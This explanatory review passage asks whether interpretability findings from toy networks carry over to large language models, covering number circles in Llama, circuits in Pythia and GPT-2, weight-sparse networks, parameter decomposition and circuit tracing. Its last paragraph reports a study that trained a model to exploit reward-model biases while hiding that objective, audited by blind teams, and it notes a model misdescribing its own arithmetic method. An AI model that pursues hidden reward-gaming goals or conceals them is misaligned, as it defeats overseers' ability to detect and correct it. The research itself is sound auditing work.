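Llama also uses the circles for tasks other than addition. Yudin moved the activations to the positions for a different sum and checked whether the answer changed to match. For addition, it did 60% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. The same formulas, fitted only to addition problems, changed the answer as intended 55% of the time for questions such as which day comes six days after Sunday, and 65% of the time for similar questions about months. So later layers use this representation, and a toy network trained on one task could not have shown that several tasks share it.

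Researchers disagree more about how models combine the numbers. Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, another production model, when it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer's rough size, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one. The two paths would fit the circles in Llama quite well, since circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit and those with longer periods narrow down the size. But this comparison is only suggestive, because the models and the methods used to study them were different.

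In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in several language models to a small share of the neurons. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer that falls within a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number. No single neuron solves the problem, but many together raise the score of the right answer. Nikankin's team called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. This may conflict less with the helix account than it seems to, because a neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 is also responding to a position on a circle of period 10. The disagreement is about whether these neurons add up to one method that works for all numbers or to a collection of partial rules that leaves gaps.

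Yudin's ablations show how much harder it is to establish that an explanation of the larger model is complete. In Nanda's modular addition network, deleting ten directions made the answers worse than guessing. In Llama, deleting the 12 directions that Goodfire had identified at layer 18 lowered accuracy only from 92% to 86% on addition and from 69% to 67% on weekdays. Yudin could fit new circles to what was left, delete those too, and repeat this until about 36 directions were gone.

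Yudin concludes that Llama keeps several copies of the circuit, but the figures are hard to reconcile. Deleting 12 newly fitted directions at layer 18 alone cut weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%. Deleting 96 across eight layers left it slightly higher, at 29%. Both results are above the 14% expected from guessing, so something outside the deleted directions also helps the model count. It is still unclear whether that is another copy of the same circuit or a different method.

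Interventions that worked on the toy network often failed on Llama. Yudin could set the toy network's answer by almost any method with nearly perfect success. In Llama, moving the activations to a new position at one layer succeeded 44% of the time for weekdays and 60% for months. Doing so at five layers at once reduced those rates to 6% and zero, probably because the combined change was much larger than anything the later layers had received in training.

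Yudin got better results with a gentler method, moving the activations from their average for Monday to their average for Friday along the curve through the days between. Along the way, the model answered "Tuesday", then "Wednesday", then "Thursday". When the activations were instead halfway along a straight line between the same two points, the model answered "Sunday".

Researchers knew from the toy networks to look for waves in language models, and they found them. But the toy networks were a poor guide to the waves' periods, how many tasks would share them, and how to change the answer safely. There is strong evidence that language models represent numbers with waves, but the claim that they add with the Clock algorithm is much less secure, especially since researchers still dispute how the Clock works in the toy networks.

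### Following one circuit from size to size

Toy networks differ from large models in task, training data and design as well as size. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues avoided most of these differences by studying Pythia, a family of models with the same design and training text. They followed circuits for a few simple language tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits appeared after similar amounts of training at every size. Individual attention heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others replaced them, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same.

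This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to study small models first. However, the study only used tasks that even small models can do, and its largest Pythia model is far smaller than frontier models.

In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues studied how a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, answers multiple-choice questions. They found that methods developed on small models could still locate the important attention heads and MLP layers, but explaining what those heads represent was harder. Some heads seemed to pick out the right letter partly by its position in the list of options. This explanation worked fairly well for ordinary questions labelled A to D, but it accounted for only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced the labels with random letters.

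Comparing models by size alone can mislead. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a puzzle with made-up words. Each prompt defines word endings for "small", "big", "one" and "many", shows three of the four combinations of size and number, and leaves the fourth for the model to complete. Pythia-12B usually wrongly copied the ending from the most similar example, but the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

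The amount of training may explain part of this. Yang and colleagues tracked OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions. At first, the ending in the nearest example had the most influence on the model's answer. The word in the question became the main influence only after between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, and accuracy did not pass chance until about 1.5 trillion. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens in total, fewer than OLMo-2-7B had seen when either change occurred. But 11 of the 16 training runs that Yang and colleagues examined never got clearly above chance, so more training is not always enough. Tigges's circuits, though stable across the Pythia family, might also have changed if those models had been trained for longer.

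### Mechanisms that toy networks had not shown

Researchers found some mechanisms, such as function-vector heads, only when they studied larger models. Pythia's 70-million-parameter model has only very weak function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop them.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found several more, including one for choosing rhymes in advance. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Many people had assumed that a transformer would choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, because it produces one token at a time.

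The same study found a circuit that, by default, makes the model decline to answer questions about people. Features that respond to familiar names switch this circuit off. If a name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person, these features can still switch the circuit off, and the model then gives a made-up answer. A network that only adds numbers needs neither mechanism, because it never has to prepare for a word several tokens ahead or decline to answer.

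## Can large networks be built or divided so that methods from small ones work?

Nanda and colleagues could explain most of a small transformer by hand because it did only one thing. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues tried to explain a single behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million weights, and their explanation was much more complicated. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A person could state the rule in one line: choose the name that has appeared only once.

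The circuit that carries out this rule has more than two dozen attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. Even this account is coarse. Wang's team treated each head as one unit, although its 64 channels can carry different information, and did not explain the MLP layers.

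Every part of this work is harder in larger models. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer and could pass information to the other. A model with twice as many layers and twice as many heads in each would have 158,976 such pairs. The work is also harder because neurons can have several meanings and parts of a model can compensate for one another. When Wang's team ablated the heads that copy the name, backup heads that had contributed little before took over much of the copying.

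A short rule describes the indirect-object task, but much of the knowledge stored in a language model has no such rule, as Lillicrap and Kording argued with their example of balloons. Better methods may make each stored fact easier to find, but they won't reduce the number of facts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

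Researchers have tried three ways to make larger networks easier to study: training networks with very few connections, dividing the weights of an ordinary network into simple pieces, and replacing part of a network with a more readable substitute.

### Training networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In an ordinary, dense network, features that share neurons interfere with each other through small, meaningless weights. Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that forcing weights to zero is a very straightforward way to be sure that no such interference remains.

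The networks start training with all their weights. After every training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They reduce the number they keep over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest networks. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. Most of the networks have eight layers, and the researchers trained all of them on Python code.

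To measure how readable the networks were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that could do it with a loss of 0.15, roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86%. They froze every part of the network outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with the same overall loss.

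The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the quoted text, where it determines which closing mark the network outputs. The circuit's four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses.

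Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The network detects whether a list is nested inside another by marking every opening bracket and averaging these marks over the text so far. A high average indicates a nested list. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, so they predicted that the network would wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and so did dense networks of similar ability. The researchers' account of the circuit therefore passes the first test of understanding, which is predicting behaviour on new inputs. The dense networks' mistake suggests that they also count brackets by averaging, although the mistake could have another cause.

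The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the short description leaves out 59 other components with another 1,217 connections. The researchers chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

The main drawback of sparse networks is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of the same ability, both to train and to run. Modern AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse network's scattered weights don't form blocks. One common chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train a readable frontier model this way. They found that making a network wider, with the same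 number of nonzero weights, improved both its ability and its readability, but they have not kept networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Within that limit, researchers can now study even individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of weights in dense networks.

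Since frontier models are dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of network with "bridges". A bridge translates a dense network's activations into a sparse network's activations, and back. The researchers put one before every attention and MLP layer, and trained the sparse network so that a calculation could begin in one network, cross a bridge and finish in the other with little change to the output.

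In one test, they found the channel in the sparse network that records the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used hand-picked channels and four-layer networks. The bridges also link the networks only between layers, so the sparse network could still calculate something differently within a layer.

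### Can pruning find a circuit that isn't there?

A circuit found by pruning may not be faithful even to the sparse network it came from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with simple English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse networks have smaller circuits. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori then changed the right answers to nonsense, with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still produced a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, although the network was unlikely to have learned such a rule. This circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

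Drori also used a version of the indirect-object task, with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". The right continuation is "him", which refers to the first name. Drori pruned the network 100 times using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full network was right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut.

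Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not the sparse training. An algorithm that can remove thousands of nodes has enough freedom to find removals whose side effects happen to produce the right answer. As with the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, the search can supply some of the computation. Drori's circuits may be worse than Gao's in this respect, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values. That made the circuits smaller, but Drori suspects it also made them less faithful.

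### Dividing the weights of an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition is a way to split up a network that already exists, so it needs no bridge. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the third version of the method, which they developed mainly at Goodfire. The first version was attribution-based parameter decomposition, named after the estimates it used to decide which pieces mattered. Each piece was as large as the network's full set of weights, so a hundred pieces took up a hundred times as much memory as the network. The second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, divides each table of weights W into much smaller pieces:

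W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how far its input points in the direction v and writes a proportional amount in the direction u. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A table can have more pieces than rows or columns, so each feature in superposition can have its own piece.

The pieces should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. A stricter requirement, which ordinary pruning doesn't check, is that removing the unneeded pieces in any combination should leave the output the same. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they would both seem unneeded if they were only ever removed together. But removing just one changes the score by 5, so both are needed under the stricter rule.

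To apply the rule, the researchers train a second network to estimate each piece's importance at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the estimated importance and r is any number from 0 to 1. When g is 1, m is always 1 and the piece stays whole. When g is 0, m equals r, so the piece may stay, disappear or shrink. Training reduces both the change in the model's output and the total importance of the pieces. In the stochastic version, r is random. The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds a search for the values of r that do the most damage.

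Without the stricter rule, a decomposition could contain one made-up piece for every training example. Each piece would produce the right output for its own example, so together they would form a lookup table that revealed nothing about the network.

The earlier versions worked on toy networks whose mechanisms researchers already knew. For example, they recovered a separate piece for each feature in the network that stores five features in two dimensions. They also recovered mechanisms spread over several neurons or layers. Other researchers used the stochastic version to find induction heads in a toy transformer.

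Bushnaq and colleagues then used the adversarial version to decompose all of a language model except the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside those tables. Its decomposition has about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each token. The table below shows how well the pieces, without the remainder Δ, reproduce the model.

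| Pieces used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. The original had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so a rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the pieces the method identifies as needed reproduce a much less capable model.

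The decomposition also only partly passes the stricter rule. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces and measured how far the model's predictions moved. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions, the result was 0.83 after a 20-step search and 25 after a 160-step search. They argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because a thorough search can exploit harmless noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

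The second network, which estimates importance, is another reason for caution. Judging by its published settings, its eight layers have about 400 million weights, six times as many as the whole model it helps to explain. Its choice of pieces could supply part of the answer, just as the decoder produced the digital sphinx's walking. The stricter rule protects against this, because an answer that depended on leaving out certain pieces would change when they were put back. But this protection is incomplete if the decomposition is only partly robust.

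Many of the pieces make sense. In the attention layers they often span several heads, which suggests that Wang's team may have used the wrong units when they described their circuit head by head. Two of the pieces work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Editing a single piece changed which emoticons the model predicts. But the researchers have studied only a few behaviours, and their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another but not the formula that connects them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a diagram, so this is not yet an exhaustive decomposition.

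In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied parameter decomposition to much larger models by fitting the pieces to one table of weights at a time. The pieces only had to reproduce that table's output, and they paired each piece with a feature in the activations. For their main comparison, they decomposed one table in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion weights.

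To test whether the pieces were readable, they showed an AI judge four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a model with about 2 billion weights, the judge succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with those from Bushnaq's method. In GPT-2 small, they found pieces that matched known roles in the indirect-object circuit, such as detecting the repeated name, although the method used no information about the circuit.

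However, Cao and colleagues left out the rule about removing pieces in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results in their tests. Their pieces are easier to read than Bushnaq's in large models, but there is less evidence that the models use them independently. As of December 2026, the model with 67 million weights seems to be the largest anyone has decomposed as a whole with this approach.

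### Replacing part of a production model

The findings about rhymes and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from circuit tracing, a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

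Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted correctly but without high confidence, so the match would probably be higher on easier text.

The researchers then correct the copy for each prompt they want to study. They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output as "error nodes", and hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes make up for whatever the features get wrong.

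With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a single weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1. The researchers draw the features and their effects as an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. They remove the less influential nodes, typically keeping about a tenth of all nodes and losing 20% of the behaviour explained. Then they group features with similar meanings by hand.

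The last step is to test the graph on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state first.

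Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. The best transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced the MLP outputs with an error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The error can be much worse on unusual text. When a prompt asked for malware in a jumble of capitals and misspellings, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write strange prompts.

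Holding the attention patterns fixed causes other failures. For example, when an induction head leads the model to follow "Aunt" with "Sally", the attribution graph shows only that an earlier "Sally" led to the output "Sally", not why the head attended to it. Researchers had already explained this step in two-layer networks, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a kind of regression from that work. Because the patterns are fixed, the graph also does not show how the model chooses the right option in a multiple-choice question.

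A transcoder can also reproduce the model's activations through different steps than the model uses. When the researchers changed the same activations in the original model and the corrected copy, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over later layers. One cause is that a feature can write to many layers at once. For a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, which is easier to read but may hide steps that the model takes.

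*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this danger in a toy network whose true circuit was known. The transcoder turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the transcoder's weights without choosing a prompt, which they compare to estimating a "connectome" of the replacement model. This worked fairly well for addition, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Elsewhere they found most connections hard to understand, partly because of interference between features. Even in addition, they had mislabelled several features when they looked only at examples of text that activated them. For instance, they had thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 stood for any sum ending in 5.

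Later work has done more to extend circuit tracing than to close these gaps. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* gave other researchers tools for models with public weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that handles pictures and text, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports replacing all 32 MLP layers of an image generator without error nodes and still getting qualitatively the same pictures.

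*Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) improves the transcoder by letting the number of active features vary from layer to layer. Its replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a version with the same number of active features in every layer. This score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input without meeting an error node, so nearly 40% of the influence still comes from error nodes.

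In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether circuit tracing needs a transcoder. They find that a model's computation can be described with about as few active MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. This avoids the risk that a transcoder works differently from the model, but researchers then have to interpret the neurons as they are, including those with several unrelated meanings.

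## What evidence would justify a conclusion about a larger network?

Circuit tracing explains a large model one prompt at a time, and it often fails. Researchers would save a lot of work if an explanation of a small network also held for a large one. Anyone who claims that it does has to say what the two networks share and give evidence from the large one.

### What can two networks have in common?

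Researchers often identify part of a network by its location, such as the fourth head in layer 3. That label means little in another network, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Neurophysiologists have a similar problem when they compare cells from different animals, so they look at several kinds of similarity, including what a cell does, when it is active and what it connects to. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of similarity for comparing parts of language models.

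| Axis | What the networks share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the part does | Both networks have heads that do this job |
| Positional | Where the part is, in absolute or relative terms | The heads are about halfway through each network |
| Developmental | When the part forms | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relational | How the part interacts with others | The heads pass information to induction heads in a later layer |
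| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. The others add confidence, because two parts can do the same job in different ways, as the lobster models did. Induction heads are a promising candidate by this standard because they correspond across models in function, timing, their link to an earlier head and, roughly, position.

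Trott tested the positional and developmental axes on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starts for each size. At 16 points in training, Trott ran ten English stories through each model and calculated the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token. In every size, the strongest head's average share began to rise sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models, this share began to rise slightly earlier and reached a higher peak.

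The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random start. So a researcher who has studied one Pythia model can predict when these heads will form in another, but not their exact layer.

The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, but any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate well. The shared starting point is better evidence. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't test the functional axis.

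*What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models and similarly found that the same concepts had their own circuits in both, but the layers that processed them and the way the circuits built up from layer to layer differed. A comparison of only two models cannot show whether design, training data or chance caused the differences.

### Recurrence across a series of sizes

A mechanism that appears at every size researchers can check is more likely to appear at the next size up. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) worked out the indirect-object circuit in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, then turned their explanation into measurements they could repeat in models with up to 2.8 billion. For each step of the circuit, they ablated the heads named in the explanation and divided the effect by that of ablating every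 head that could have influenced the step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer.

These measurements could have come out low, so they are better evidence than a resemblance between heads. But the larger models also used heads that detect repeated names, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked. Larger models tended to have circuits with more parts, and the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Someone looking only for an exact copy of the small circuit would have missed parts of the larger ones.

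The Pythia models share a design and training text, so they are probably more alike than models from different companies. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits for the same tasks differ between designs even when the models all have about a billion parameters. If this is also true of frontier models, each family will need its own analysis. A convincing series would therefore vary the design and training data as well as the size.

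Automated tools might make it easy to analyse each network separately, and then nobody would need to transfer findings from one to another. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of the results. This is a good reason to study generalisation as a science. For a safety decision about one model, though, a reliable analysis of that model would be better evidence than any argument from a smaller one.

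Recurrence can also be misleading if a task has more than one mechanism. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), averaging over many examples of a task can merge several mechanisms into a single circuit. In one case, a circuit for problems with three operands also handled problems with two, but the circuit for two could not handle three. Two models might therefore seem to share a circuit when they share only some of the mechanisms merged into it.

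### Predictions written down in advance

Researchers who expect to find a mechanism in a large model have a good chance of finding something that fits. Drori used pruning and found circuits for a nonsense rule, and Sutter used flexible maps to match algorithms to networks that had learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this by writing down, before they examine the large model, which parts they expect to matter, how large the effects should be and what result would count as failure.

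*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) comes fairly close to this. The method starts with scores for how much each part of a small model matters for a task. It learns which parts of a larger model correspond to them, then uses the scores and these correspondences to predict the larger model's circuit without the usual search. The researchers tried it on six tasks and two model families. It worked best when going from a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion, and less well over larger size gaps and in the Qwen-2.5 family. Some predicted circuits were more faithful than those a standard method found directly in the larger model.

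This is encouraging, but the method predicts only which parts matter, not what they do. The gap in size is also small compared with the gap between the modular addition network and a model with a trillion parameters, which would be more than four million times as large.

Gao's prediction about long nested lists was more informative because it came from an account of how the bracket circuit works. There seems to be no published case in which researchers used a toy network to make such a prediction about a frontier model and recorded it before testing.

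A contest with hidden answers can also stop researchers from adjusting their explanations to fit the results. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) designed one around olympiad mathematics in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a way of changing the problem, such as using different numbers. They must predict whether the model will still solve the changed versions. The final test uses 30 problems that the organisers keep private.

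In a trial with one model of 8 billion parameters, a classifier that used the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and one that used signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Neither classifier describes how the model solves a problem, so even if one clearly outperformed the other, that would not prove that anyone understood the mechanism.

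### Interventions with the predicted effect

An explanation of a large model should also predict what happens when researchers change the model's internal activity. The worm's wiring diagram lacked this kind of evidence because it didn't record responses to stimulation.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of ablating a part with the effect of ablating randomly chosen parts of the same size. Without this comparison, researchers might credit a circuit with damage that any ablation of that size would cause. They also recommend measuring specificity:

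specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on all the behaviours tested

Suppose ablating a circuit lowers a model's score on addition by 30 points and its scores on several other tasks by a total of 10 points. The specificity is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. This figure depends on which other tasks the researchers include. If they test only addition, as in a toy network with one task, the specificity is always 1.

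### Inputs unlike those used to find the mechanism

Nanda's team could in principle check their explanation of the modular addition network on every possible input. Nobody can do this for a language model, so an explanation of how one works has to hold on inputs that researchers did not use to find it.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed how an explanation can fail this test. They trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open. The researchers then simplified the numbers that determine which positions an attention head takes information from, as interpretability researchers often do before trying to explain a head.

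With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original network generalises.

Another simplification had the opposite fault. Friedman's team made the head attend only to the token with the highest attention score. This version matched the original on new arrangements of brackets but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. A simplification that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore not match it on another.

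The problem also appeared in somewhat larger networks that the researchers trained to predict Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When the task was to repeat a name from earlier in the code, simplifying one head left the prediction unchanged 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% of the time in the other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, so even a well-understood mechanism can be hard to summarise accurately. These networks were still small. The researchers also simplified only one head at a time, and errors could be larger in an account of a whole circuit.

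Interventions on familiar inputs can mislead in a similar way. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. The training examples fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on strings like this one.

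Some networks had heads that tracked where the closing brackets had outnumbered the opening ones. When these heads were visible on familiar strings, the network usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones, so the researchers could predict its behaviour from its internal activity. But removing the attention pattern of the most common kind of tracking head made networks follow the rule better. The presence of these heads therefore helped predict whether a network would follow the rule, but they weren't the mechanism that carried it out.

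Li's team also made all the heads spread their attention evenly. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but considerably changed many networks' behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. An ablation's small effect on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part is unimportant.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide further support for causal evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether language models would answer correctly on tasks such as retrieving facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, features with a known causal role in the behaviour gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to cause.

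The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues could learn which heads reliably indicated the rule because they had hundreds of trained networks to compare. Nobody has hundreds of comparable frontier models, so such a correlation would be hard to establish for them, and causal evidence from the model being studied matters more.

### How much stays unexplained

An explanation of a large model should come with a figure for how much it leaves out. For methods that replace part of a model with a reconstruction, Barez and colleagues suggest a measure called loss recovery:

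loss recovery = (loss with the part ablated − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the part ablated − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3, which rises to 8 when researchers set a layer to zero and to 3.5 when they replace the layer with a reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 4.5 of the 5 points of added loss, or 90%. If the researchers had compared it with replacing the layer with its average activity, the loss might have risen only to 4. The same reconstruction would then recover 0.5 of 1 point, or 50%. A high percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared the reconstruction with. A small rise in loss can also correspond to a large drop in ability, as it did in Bushnaq's decomposition.

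Barez's team also recommend reporting the share of inputs on which the identified parts have a meaningful effect, along with examples where the explanation fails. They note that researchers often publish selected successes. Readers then cannot tell whether a mechanism accounts for most of a behaviour or only for the examples in the paper.

### Tests where someone knows the answer

Some of what remains unexplained may be due to limitations in the method. Researchers can estimate how much by testing the method on a mechanism they already understand, as Jonas and Kording did with a microprocessor.

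Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to a known mechanism in GPT-2 small. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and examined the most influential features for this prompt.

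The match was partial. Many of the features promoted later years, but one of the most influential mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year was, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

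Some of these oddities may come from the experiment. The researchers measured each feature's effect separately and chose features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna's team combined many prompts. The transcoder may also have split a general rule into special cases. If so, researchers who find narrow features in a frontier model can't be sure whether the special cases come from the model or the transcoder.

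Another option is to train a known objective into a model and test whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit biases in the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal that this was its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, did not find it.

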